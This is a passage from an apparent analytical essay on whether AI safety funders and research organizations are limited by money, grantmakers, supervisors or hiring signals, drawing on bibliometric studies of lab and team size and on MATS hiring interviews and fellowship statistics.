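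Both were encouraging readers to become grantmakers, and neither said how many good proposals funders had turned down. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says the field will need dozens more grantmakers, but it adds little independent evidence because it quotes Muehlhauser in support and Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours.

Asya Bergal, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, wrote about a shortage of people more generally in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She used "capacity" to mean talented people working on catastrophic risks, and argued that many new hires at research groups would do more good by recruiting and training others. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on such risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organization that her team funded among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal cautioned that some respondents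 came through organizations that do this kind of work, and that they knew who was running the survey.

The survey suggests that these programmes can bring people into the field, but it doesn't show how many of them research groups could supervise. One reader commented that good people and projects become the bottleneck when money becomes plentiful, so training people is a way to prepare. Another thought that perhaps half of those starting out in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research.

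### Whether the field or its funders are at capacity

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, was puzzled by Muehlhauser's post. He could immediately name five organizations that he thought could absorb another $10 million, including METR, which evaluates AI systems, and MATS Research. He asked why money should sit in an account if these organizations still needed it.

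Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organization that Coefficient Giving thinks well of might still need money:

- It wants funding from other donors, so that it doesn't depend on one.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving requires for the price.
- It has recently found new uses for money, and Coefficient Giving can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a grantmaker to look at its request.

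Only the reason about value for money suggests that the field is running out of good ways to spend money. Two others describe a shortage of grantmakers' time, and the remaining one is about the grantee's independence. Muehlhauser also said that Coefficient Giving could take on only so many early-career grantmakers before it needed more experienced managers, so the funder has a limit much like the one Penrose described.

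A reader, Marcus Abramovitch, wondered whether the field had too few grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 made grants, or one grantmaker for every 28 people. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the existing workforce was the wrong comparison, because much of the job is finding founders and creating new organizations. Abramovitch answered that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

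This disagreement is partly about what grantmakers add. If they mostly approve requests from organizations that everyone already trusts, one person could direct a very large amount of money, and hiring more grantmakers would achieve little. If they mostly start new organizations, each new grantmaker increases the number of good uses for money. Muehlhauser expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and starting new projects.

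Funders can also give money away faster by checking grants less thoroughly. When another reader suggested this, Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, funders already expected less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* confirms that the funder has shortened its investigations and that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

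Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It has also made larger grants, including $160 million, almost as much as its 2024 total, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

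Other funders expect to grow too. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin*, many of which are best guesses, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure and has an estimated two staff working on AI safety.

A funder that can triple its giving in a year evidently did not face a fixed limit. But large grants can move the problem to the grantee. Resolution's managers now have to find enough people and projects to use $160 million well, and it will take years to find out whether they have. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It also expects to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones, so such rejections don't always indicate a staff shortage.

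### What gets lost when the meanings mix

All of these people are asking how much good the next dollar or the next person would do, which is close to what development economists mean by absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal were asking how much a firm could learn from others. An organization can be good at using new money and people but bad at learning from others, or the reverse. A group of mathematicians might make excellent use of another $2 million but understand almost nothing that interpretability researchers publish. Another group might follow the whole field closely but have nobody to supervise a new hire.

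The remedies differ as well. If a group can't use more money this year, a funder might give it less, spread the grant over several years or ask for fewer reports. Slower funding won't help a group that can't understand outside work. The group has to do some of its own research in the same area, even if the early results aren't worth much, because that is how its members learn to recognize good work by others.

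Lockout is the most useful idea that funders miss when they use only the aid meaning of absorptive capacity. Suppose a funder rejects every proposal in an unfamiliar area because none looks strong. It then never hires anyone who understands the area, and in three years it still can't recognize a strong proposal. The funder may conclude that the area can't absorb money, when the problem is its own lack of knowledge. A few small grants could be worth making for what the funder would learn, although the same reasoning can justify almost any bad grant.

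Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about relying on one gatekeeper may also apply to a field where one funder provides well over half of the philanthropic money. On the Manifund platform, individual regrantors make independent decisions, which spreads the judgement over more people, but the bulletin's forecast for its 2026 grants is only about $6 million.

### How to measure the limit

Unspent money is an unreliable sign that an organization has reached its limit, because an organization can spend money it can't use well. Suppose the invented organization of 20 people receives an extra $3 million for a year, and each researcher costs $150,000. Its four leads can take on only 4 new researchers, who cost $600,000, which leaves $2.4 million. The director could spend $600,000 of that on raising the existing researchers' pay by 25% and the other $1.8 million on computing. Higher pay might keep good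 people and the computing might make new experiments possible, or the money might achieve very little, but the accounts would look the same either way.

Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Both may be sensible, but they allow spending to grow much faster than supervision, so rising expenditure can't show that a field is absorbing money well.

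Unspent money is more informative in combination with what happens to proposals:

| What happens | Likely limit |
|---|---|
| A funder has money left and good proposals are waiting | Grantmakers' time |
| A funder has money left but few good proposals | Founders and ideas for projects |
| A funder has no money left and rejects good proposals | Money |
| Grantees receive money but can't fill their posts | Recruitment or supervision |

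Hazell's and Muehlhauser's accounts mostly describe proposals that are waiting, though Muehlhauser adds that founders are scarce too. Hiring managers told MATS Research that supervisors are in short supply, which suggests that some grantees are also at their limit. Funders could check by recording why they rejected each proposal and asking grantees how much of last year's money they have left and which posts are still empty.

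The value of the marginal grant would be the best measure, but it is the hardest to obtain. A funder's successes are weak evidence of it, because they show the value of the best grants or, at most, the average. MATS Research grew out of a $250,000 grant in 2019, but this doesn't show what the least promising $250,000 of a billion-dollar budget achieves.

A funder could estimate the marginal value by choosing at random among the proposals closest to its cut-off. If it can't decide between 40 proposals, it could fund 20 by lottery and ask outside researchers a few years later to assess what all 40 applicants had done. Some science funders already use lotteries for borderline applications. In AI safety, the comparison would be noisy, because a few projects might account for most of the value and the assessors would disagree about which ones. Many of the rejected applicants would also find money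 elsewhere, particularly if donations grow as much as these funders expect.

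## Research group size and scientific output

AI safety has too few research groups, and too little agreement about what counts as good work, for researchers to measure how output changes with group size. Biology has thousands of groups and a long publication record, so researchers can use it to study whether output per person falls as a group grows. The answer depends partly on how they define a group.

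"Group size" can refer to the size of a lab, a team of authors or a department. Suppose a biologist runs a lab of 7 people in a department of 40 such labs, or 280 people. If she writes a paper with two of her staff and six people from other universities, the team has 9 members. Small labs could get more done per person even if large teams wrote the most influential papers and large departments made the best use of expensive equipment.

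*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 papers on whether research becomes more productive with scale. Nine found different results in different situations. The table sorts the rest by the unit they studied, except for four that studied units not listed there.

| As size grows, output... | One investigator | Research team | Department | University or institute |
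|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises more than proportionally | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Rises in proportion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises less than proportionally | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Is best at a medium size | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows no clear pattern | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Scale seems to help whole institutions more than teams, perhaps because institutions can share equipment and specialists. But a count like this weights weak and strong studies equally. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study with a contrary finding. Among institutions receiving between $3 million and $440 million a year from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), those with more money had lower scientific productivity.

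### Labs under one investigator

For *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker emailed 2,849 principal investigators (scientists who run their own labs) in British biology departments. They analysed the 398 who replied and had been at the same institution for five years. The average lab had 7.3 people, including the investigator, three PhD students and two postdocs (researchers with a doctorate, usually on temporary contracts). Labs had published an average of 22 papers in five years, with a range of 0 to 177.

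The number of papers rose in proportion to lab size to the power of 0.57, so a lab twice as large published about 48% more papers, or 26% fewer per person. That drop in output per person is close to the one in the largest GitHub study of software teams. Lab size explained less than a fifth of the variation between labs.

These figures seem to suggest that large labs waste their members' time. However, Cook and colleagues also found that a straight line fitted the data well:

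papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9*x*

Here *x* is the number of people in the lab besides the investigator.

| People in the lab | Papers in five years | Papers per person | Papers added by the last person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | n/a |
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Average product falls steeply in this table while marginal product stays the same, so the twentieth person adds as many papers as the second. The average falls only because the investigator's own ten papers are divided among more people in a bigger lab. A falling average therefore doesn't by itself show that people in large labs get in one another's way.

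The investigator's ten papers may include some led by other labs, though, since someone with no staff can still appear on many papers by helping those labs. The papers in the study had 9.3 authors on average, and the investigator was first or last author (the usual places for whoever led the work) on only about half of them.

If each lead in the invented organization counted as an investigator, four labs of five people would publish about 71 papers in five years, compared with 46 for one lab of twenty. Five more researchers would add 9.5 papers, but one new lead with four researchers would add 17.7. Cook and colleagues therefore recommend funding more investigators with small labs, unless other staff cost less than about a fifth as much as an investigator. They acknowledge that the extra investigators would probably be less able on average than existing ones.

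Who joins a lab also affects how much it publishes. Cook and colleagues estimated that a postdoc adds 3.5 papers over five years, a PhD student 1.5 and other researchers 2.0 each. They found no clear effect for technicians. Doubling a lab's size was associated with only about 9% more citations per paper each year.

*Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) uses complete staff lists from the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covering 119 investigators between 1966 and 2000. The lists contain 1,482 yearly observations of labs, which averaged about 14 members. Larger labs published more, and postdocs accounted for most of the papers.

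The pattern changed when Conti and Liu looked only at papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. PhD students contributed as much to these papers as postdocs who had won their own fellowships, while other postdocs made no detectable difference. Technicians had no visible effect on the total number of papers but were important for those in the three prestigious journals. A director who only counted papers would therefore undervalue PhD students and technicians. Because winning a fellowship is a sign of ability, giving fellowships to the other postdocs wouldn't necessarily make them more productive.

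Neither study shows how hiring someone would affect a given lab's output. Cook and colleagues measured each lab's size on the day they contacted the investigator and counted its papers from roughly the previous five years. Publishing more could therefore have caused a lab to grow, since a lab that published well in 2009 could have used those papers to win the grant that paid for its 2012 staff.

Labs that closed are also missing from the British data. If small labs that publish little tend to close, the surviving ones look more productive than a typical new lab would be. But a large lab that loses its grants may shrink and enter the data as an unproductive small one. These two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is bigger.

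### When better scientists get more money

NIH had a similar problem when it tried to spread its money more widely. *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*, by Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues, compared investigators' grant support with the citation influence of their papers and found diminishing returns. In 2017, NIH announced a limit on the support any one investigator could receive. According to *The data and analysis underlying NIH’s decision to cap research support*, the limit was equivalent to three R01s, NIH's standard research grants, and NIH withdrew it a month later after scientists objected.

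In Calling Bullshit's *The NIH's "Rule of 21"* (2017), the biologist Carl Bergstrom explained the main flaw in the analysis. It compared investigators who had different amounts of funding, but the policy would change how much each investigator receives. If reviewers do their job well, the best-funded investigators are also the ones who use money best.

Suppose three investigators hold one, two and three grants. They produce 1, 2 and 2.2 papers per grant respectively, however many grants they have, so their totals are 1, 4 and 6.6 papers. Moving one grant from the best-funded investigator to the worst-funded would lose 2.2 papers and gain 1, for a net loss of 1.2. Comparing the totals would wrongly suggest a gain of 0.4 papers, because a second grant appears to add 3 papers and a third only 2.6.

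Bergstrom's argument applies to staff as well as money. Able investigators attract more postdocs, so comparing labs probably exaggerates how much an extra postdoc would add to an average lab. The true figure may be lower than 1.9 papers, and it may fall as a lab grows, even though output rises linearly with size across labs.

NIH returned to the idea in June, when it asked for comments on limiting how many project grants an investigator can hold at once (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Seeks Community Input on Proposal to Cap Research Grants*). R&D World reports that a limit of four could free up to $3.5 billion, and that the proposal cites research suggesting that small teams produce more transformational work than large hierarchies.

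The best-known research of that kind counts how many authors a paper has, whereas the proposed limit applies to how many grants an investigator holds. An investigator with two grants can join a paper with thirty authors, and one with six grants can run a large lab whose members publish in pairs. A finding that small teams write better papers therefore wouldn't show that small labs do better work.

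### Whether small teams disrupt science

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a revised version in 2019. They used the disruption index, which asks whether later researchers who cite a paper also cite the work it built on:

*D* = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*)

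*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means the paper has completely displaced its references, and a score of −1 means every later paper that cites it also cites its references.

Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Wu and colleagues suggested that small teams use older and less popular ideas, while large ones develop recent successes. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained when they compared papers by the same author and controlled for subject.

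Two of Wu and colleagues' less famous findings are relevant to a field like AI safety. Small teams were not consistently more disruptive than large ones in computing and engineering, where researchers often publish in conference proceedings that the database left out. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues thought cautious reviewers might be responsible, or that teams might feel bound to the plan they had proposed.

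Critics have since argued that the index penalizes long reference lists, which large teams tend to have. Suppose 10 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 4 cite both the paper and one of its references, and 6 cite only the references. The paper's score is (10 − 4)/20 = 0.3. If the paper had listed one more well-known source, 2 of the 10 might also cite that source, and another 20 papers might cite the source but not the paper. The score would then be (8 − 6)/40 = 0.05, although the research is the same.

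Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, controlled for the number of references and citations and found that disruption rose very slightly with team size, by 0.09 of a standard deviation between 2 and 25 authors. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, argued in reply that disruption appeared to rise because the study counted only the first five years of citations, and that the negative relationship between team size and disruption returned over longer periods.

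Each side had made several reasonable choices that the other hadn't. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, therefore ran 320 versions of the analysis on the same data, and about 69% of them supported Wu and colleagues. They considered 60 of the versions most defensible, all of which compared each author's papers with one another and controlled for citations. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these.

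The effect was tiny, though. On average, a team of 7 scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a team of 2. By comparison, an author at the 90th percentile for disruption scored 30% of a standard deviation above the median author. Leibel and Bornmann doubt that an effect this small matters much in practice.

Two papers reopened the dispute in October 2026. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. The recalculated disruption index rose with team size. They also proposed a measure that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. By this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

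Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, responded that the new measure makes almost everything look disruptive. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 20. Even if all 20 papers citing that reference also cite the paper, the paper's score against it is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. Most papers have many such little-cited references, and these dominate the average. The new measure gave a positive score to 106 of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the original index classed as developing earlier work.

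This is a strong objection to the new measure, but it doesn't account for the result of the deletion experiment. Lin and colleagues did compare papers with equally long reference lists, and found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work in the most developmental 5%. That comparison doesn't show whether single authors produce more of the most disruptive work. Huang and Xie also warn that their results don't show the effect of adding an author to a paper. Researchers dispute whether the effect of team size is positive or negative, and most estimates of it are very small, so a director has little reason to choose a team's size to make its work more disruptive.

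### Who leads within a team

Two teams of the same size can divide the work differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, collected 89,575 statements in which authors described who did what on a paper. They classed people who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research as leads, and the rest as support. A team of eight with two leads has a lead ratio of 0.25 and is hierarchical, or "tall", while a team of eight with six leads has a ratio of 0.75 and is flat.

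Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict the lead ratio for another 16 million papers from features such as the authors' career age and publication record. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ratios, so they are accurate enough to find broad patterns but unreliable for any particular paper.

Flat teams produced more novel combinations of topics than hierarchical teams and less work that only developed existing ideas. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leads published more in hierarchical teams, while support authors published more in flat ones. A hierarchical lab could therefore seem very productive to an evaluator who looked only at its head's publications.

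The same differences appeared among one person's papers when that person moved between flatter and taller teams. This rules out innovative people's preference for flat teams as the explanation, but flat and tall teams may still take on different kinds of projects. A risky new idea may need several people to think it through, whereas a large routine experiment needs one person to design it and many to collect the data. Xu and colleagues leave the cause open. Their measure of development is the disputed disruption index with its sign reversed, but their measure of novelty doesn't depend on that index.

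*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) used differences in career age as a proxy for hierarchy and also found that flatter teams had more impact. Its flat teams are those whose members are at similar points in their careers, whereas Xu and colleagues call a team flat when its members share the intellectual work. Neither definition depends on how many people report to one manager. By Xu's definition, a research lead with four researchers could run a flat team by letting them help choose the question, and a lead with twelve could run a very hierarchical one.

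### Direction in industrial laboratories

University scientists mostly choose their own questions, but a company needs at least some of its scientists to work on its problems. In *Scientists in Organizations* (1966), Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews examined how much direction scientists need by studying about 1,300 scientists and engineers in eleven American laboratories run by companies, government and a university. They judged performance by colleagues' ratings and by papers, patents and reports.

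Scientists tended to perform best when they had a strong say in their own goals but other people influenced those goals too. In the most loosely run departments, the people with the most freedom did rather poorly, perhaps because nobody was challenging their ideas. Managers may give scientists more influence because they perform well, so this correlation, again, may not be causal. It still counts against the idea that a lead can supervise more researchers by leaving them alone, without their work suffering.

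Direction can vary within one team, as it did in the team that invented the transistor at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Michael Riordan and Lillian Hoddeson tell the team's history in *Crystal Fire* (1997). After the Second World War, the physicist William Shockley led this semiconductor team of about six people, including the physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, a chemist and a circuit specialist. He also helped run the larger solid-state group that the team belonged to.

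Shockley proposed a design for a solid-state amplifier, but it failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the material caused the failure, and the team turned to studying surfaces. Bardeen and Brattain built the first working transistor in December 1947, with little day-to-day direction from Shockley. Shockley then managed the team differently, though its size had hardly changed. He kept Bardeen and Brattain away from much of the follow-up work, and Bardeen left for a university in 1951.

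Historians write about this team because it succeeded, so it can't show that six is a good size for a team. The team also belonged to an organization of several thousand people, whose other departments supplied purified materials and expert advice. An independent nonprofit of six would have to buy these or do without.

### Whether there is a best size

Claims of an optimal group size usually rely on a curve that rises and then falls. Jeremy Berg, then director of NIGMS, the NIH institute that funds much basic biology, counted the papers that came from investigators' grants. Cook and colleagues report that output in this analysis peaked at funding of about $750,000 a year per investigator, but that Berg gave no statistical evidence for the peak. In a follow-up post, *Another Look at Measuring the Scientific Output and Impact of NIGMS Grants* (2010), Berg restated the finding more modestly,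 saying that output had not increased linearly with funding.

*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* puts the peak in marginal return at about $400,000 per investigator. The graph plots marginal returns on a logarithmic scale, which can show only positive numbers, so total output was still rising at every funding level shown, including those above the peak. A funder might have good reason to move money to other investigators at that point, but only if the comparison between investigators were free of the bias that Bergstrom described.

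*Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* fitted curves to professors' publication records, and the curves peaked at groups of more than six. No more than about 10% of the professors worked in groups that large, so the location of the peak depended on data from a few people. The curves explained at most 6% more of the variation than straight lines did, and usually less than 3% more. Cook and colleagues made the same comparison for British labs and found that a curve fitted no better than a straight line.

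There is therefore no good evidence for an optimal size. Output per person seems to fall as labs grow, but total output keeps rising across the observed sizes. The largest British lab had 31 people, and most had fewer than ten, so the data can't show what would happen if one investigator tried to lead fifty.

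## What limits hiring at AI safety research organizations

Most of the evidence about the growth of AI safety groups comes from asking the people who do the hiring. The fullest account is based on 23 interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025, and much of what others have since written draws on it.

### What hiring managers told MATS

One person, John Teichman, conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, aiming to include AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviewees had founded an organization, led a team or programme, or managed hiring. Relatively few worked on governance.

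They said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money for more. Organizations therefore look for people who need very little supervision, most of whom are already experienced. The invented organization, whose leads have time for four typical newcomers a year, could hire eight if each needed half as much help. A director might reasonably leave a post empty for months to find someone like that.

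The shortage of supervision also makes a bad hire more damaging, so employers want strong evidence about a candidate. MATS Research found that employers relied most on having worked with the person or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, ahead of interviews, credentials or publications. Employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

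A hypothetical example shows why a trusted reference is so useful. Suppose 100 people apply and 10 of them would do well. If 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the others pass an interview and a test, 8 good candidates and 9 poor ones remain. If the organization hires four of these 17 at random, about two will do well. If references raise the share of good candidates to 80%, about three will. Without references, the organization would have to hire about seven people to get three who do well, and supervising them would take 2.7 lead-years instead of the 1.6 needed for four hires.

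Interviewees disagreed about how to get better evidence about candidates. Some wanted to watch them for longer, because a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but allow them to assess four or five times as many people.

Supervision wasn't the limit everywhere. Some larger, well-established organizations had room for more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

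The report summarizes interviewees' impressions. It doesn't show how many interviewees held each view, how many posts were unfilled or how many people each lead supervised. People who supervise others may also notice a shortage of supervisors more readily than a shortage of good ideas.

MATS also has a stake in the answer. MATS (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit dedicated to solving the field's talent pipeline, and it is moving to three fellowships a year. It was asking for donations when it published the interviews, and a report that the field needs better-prepared people helps it raise money. The main finding is somewhat more credible because it is less convenient for MATS, many of whose fellows are juniors who will themselves need supervising.

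A reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in MATS's previous hiring report, from 2024. The reply was that MATS hadn't formally assessed them, but that its categories of researcher still seemed sound.

### How selective the fellowships are

Fellowships publish more numbers than employers do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports acceptance rates below 3%, which apply to many programmes but not all. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 fellowship and 126 (5.7%) received offers. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* reports that SPAR, a part-time online programme with more than 200 participants, accepts about 20% of applicants.

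A low acceptance rate can make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, which have 40 places each. Each fellowship accepts 4% of its applicants, but 20% of the people get a place if nobody takes more than one.

At MATS, about 800 applicants reached the stage at which mentors review them, but mentors ranked only 189. Of those, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The small number left over may mean that a shortage of places is not the only limit. But the lists may also be short because places are few. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, and a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people.

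The field doesn't seem to lack people willing to mentor. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for its winter 2026 programme. Perhaps MATS thought many of those it rejected would supervise badly, or it could not afford more fellows. Mentoring one fellow for ten weeks is also a much smaller commitment than employing a junior researcher.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on its author's unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If a place stays empty when a mentor is available, either too few applicants meet the standard or the programme can't tell which ones do, so a shortage of supervisors can't be the reason. The survey adds that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance, and that reviewers with thousands of applications have little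 time for each.

Most people who complete a fellowship seem to find work in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several programmes, found a similar rate. Its author worked quickly, relied partly on subjective judgement, and included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who left the field may have been less likely to do so.

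These figures don't rule out a severe shortage of supervision for juniors, because they describe a heavily selected group from earlier, smaller cohorts. They don't show whether the field can employ most of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026.

*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 advertised posts at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026, not counting the leading AI companies. Only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Organizations fill many senior posts through their networks without advertising them, so the senior share of all openings may be even larger.

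### Whether operators are scarcer than researchers

The shortage may be greatest among people who don't do research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people running leading AI safety organizations, who had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. The list doesn't include senior research supervisors, but Barnes was writing for job hunters and may have chosen profiles they could act on.

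*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes operational posts as among the hardest to fill, especially senior ones such as head of operations. It argues that a good head of operations could allow an organization to hire several more researchers. Suppose each of the four leads in the invented organization spends a tenth of the year on contracts, visas and recruitment. An operations manager who took over this work would free 0.4 lead-years, enough to supervise one more newcomer this year or between two and three settled researchers in the long run. A shortage of supervision can therefore result partly from a shortage of administrators.

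Research managers could relieve the leads more directly. The survey lists these managers among the hardest people to find, although someone can manage researchers well without being an outstanding researcher.

Organizers of training programmes for the field say research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements. They count about seven fellowships for non-research staff, with about 300 graduates expected in 2026. They published these figures while recruiting for a new programme of this kind, so they too had a stake in the answer.

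The core requirements include commitment to reducing risks from AI and familiarity with the field. Together these rule out most experienced managers, though whether they should is disputed. Several people who run or hire for AI safety organizations told interviewers that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most of these jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to acquire. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to manage its relations with other institutions, and was very pleased with the result.

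A reader who had run a small AI safety organization doubted that newcomers could learn enough about AI strategy in weeks without far more individual mentoring than anyone provides, and suspected that people who thought they could had low standards. He argued that a newcomer can reduce other people's views to a few bullet points and wrongly think they have understood them, as he said he had done himself. If he is right, hiring outsiders relieves the leads of administration but gives them more teaching to do. Whether weeks are enough probably depends on the job, since an accountant needs to know much less about AI strategy than someone who chooses which programmes to run.

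*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also claims that almost no pools of people outside the AI safety community have experience building a field. Readers objected, and one pointed to the environmental movement, trade unions and religious organizations, which have employed organizers for decades. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or professional network. That is more a recruitment problem than a shortage of people.

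The shortage is worse at some organizations than at others. A small, established research organization told the same interviewers that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because it had recently filled its vacancy through a personal recommendation.

### Organizations that grew or shrank

Few AI safety organizations have published enough about their growth to show what limited it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest, started a new line of research in 2017 and recruited software engineers for it. In December 2020 MIRI announced that progress had been too slow and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication over technical research. MIRI says it retreated because the research wasn't succeeding. A few more supervisors might have recognized this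 sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily have found a better research direction.

Anonymous critics of the research leadership at Redwood Research, which works mainly on control, wrote in 2023 that the group had hired almost entirely from the effective altruism community and had few senior machine-learning researchers. They compared the experience of the most senior one, who had spent four years at OpenAI, to that of a new PhD graduate. A reader questioned the three years of software experience they gave for one leader, who seemed to have more than ten. If the critics were broadly right, a group can hire without many experienced supervisors, but this doesn't establish that its research suffered as a result.

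FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in July 2022, had 12 full-time staff by December 2023. That is faster than the hypothetical organization could grow from within. But a new group can hire its first leads already trained, and the headcount doesn't measure how much time those leads spent supervising.

An organization can also expand its work without expanding its staff. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, had only three employees until spring 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Student organizers do most of the outreach. A research group can't easily copy this, because somebody still has to check the results.

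### Five explanations and what they predict

The evidence so far could fit several explanations for why organizations with money and applicants don't hire more people. They make different predictions:

| Main limit | Vacancies | Pay | Time to hire | Output after hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few supervisors | Mostly senior posts | Rises for people who can supervise | Long for senior posts | Falls per person if leads take on more juniors |
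| High hiring standards | Posts stay open at every level | Rises for the few who qualify | Long | High for nearly everyone hired |
| Poor signals of quality | Posts stay open while good applicants are rejected | Rises for people with trusted references | Long, with many tests | Varies a lot, and tests predict it badly |
| Few good projects | Few, even when money is available | Rises for people with promising ideas | Short for ordinary research posts | Extra people add little |
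| Uncertain funding | Few permanent posts, with a jump after each large grant | Higher for temporary posts, to make up for the risk | Short once money arrives | Normal until the grant ends |

Many advertised posts have senior titles. This could reflect either a shortage of supervisors or high hiring standards, because an employer who wants only excellent people may ask for experience.

Pay fits the first explanation less well. If supervisors were the main limit, organizations should pay a premium to attract them. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that leading an AI safety organization often brings no more pay or status than technical research, though this is an impression rather than an analysis of salaries. The lack of extra pay or status might also help explain the shortage of supervisors, since it gives researchers little reason to give up their own work to manage other people's.

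Accounts of how long hiring takes fit better with the explanation that organizations have high standards and poor signals of who meets them. One experienced applicant for a job managing a small team described an eight-stage process that lasted eight months. Another organization received 670 applications for one post. Several applicants had the impression that employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. The applicants were interviewed about their experiences by people who were also trying to enter the field, and people who have struggled to get a job are more likely to volunteer for such interviews.

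There is little evidence about output after hiring. One employer found that some candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obviously relevant background did very well. This supports the explanation that hiring signals are unreliable, at least for operations. To test it for researchers, an employer would have to follow up the finalists it rejected. If many of them did equally good work elsewhere, its selection process was a large part of the problem.

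A lack of good projects seems to be a weaker explanation for limited hiring in 2026. MATS Research found strong demand for people who can quickly run experiments on existing research agendas, so many groups evidently have work for them. Most of the technical organizations interviewed expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. MIRI's history suggests that a lack of good projects can still limit hiring at a particular group. In 2021, when a reader asked what it would take to employ a thousand alignment researchers and engineers, Redwood listed the supply of tractable projects as one of the field's bottlenecks.

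Uncertain funding probably limits hiring less now that funders have expanded, but a one-year grant still makes it risky to offer someone a permanent job. Even MATS Research, one of the field's best-known organizations, wrote that it could not run its upcoming programmes or keep some essential staff without three donors it named.

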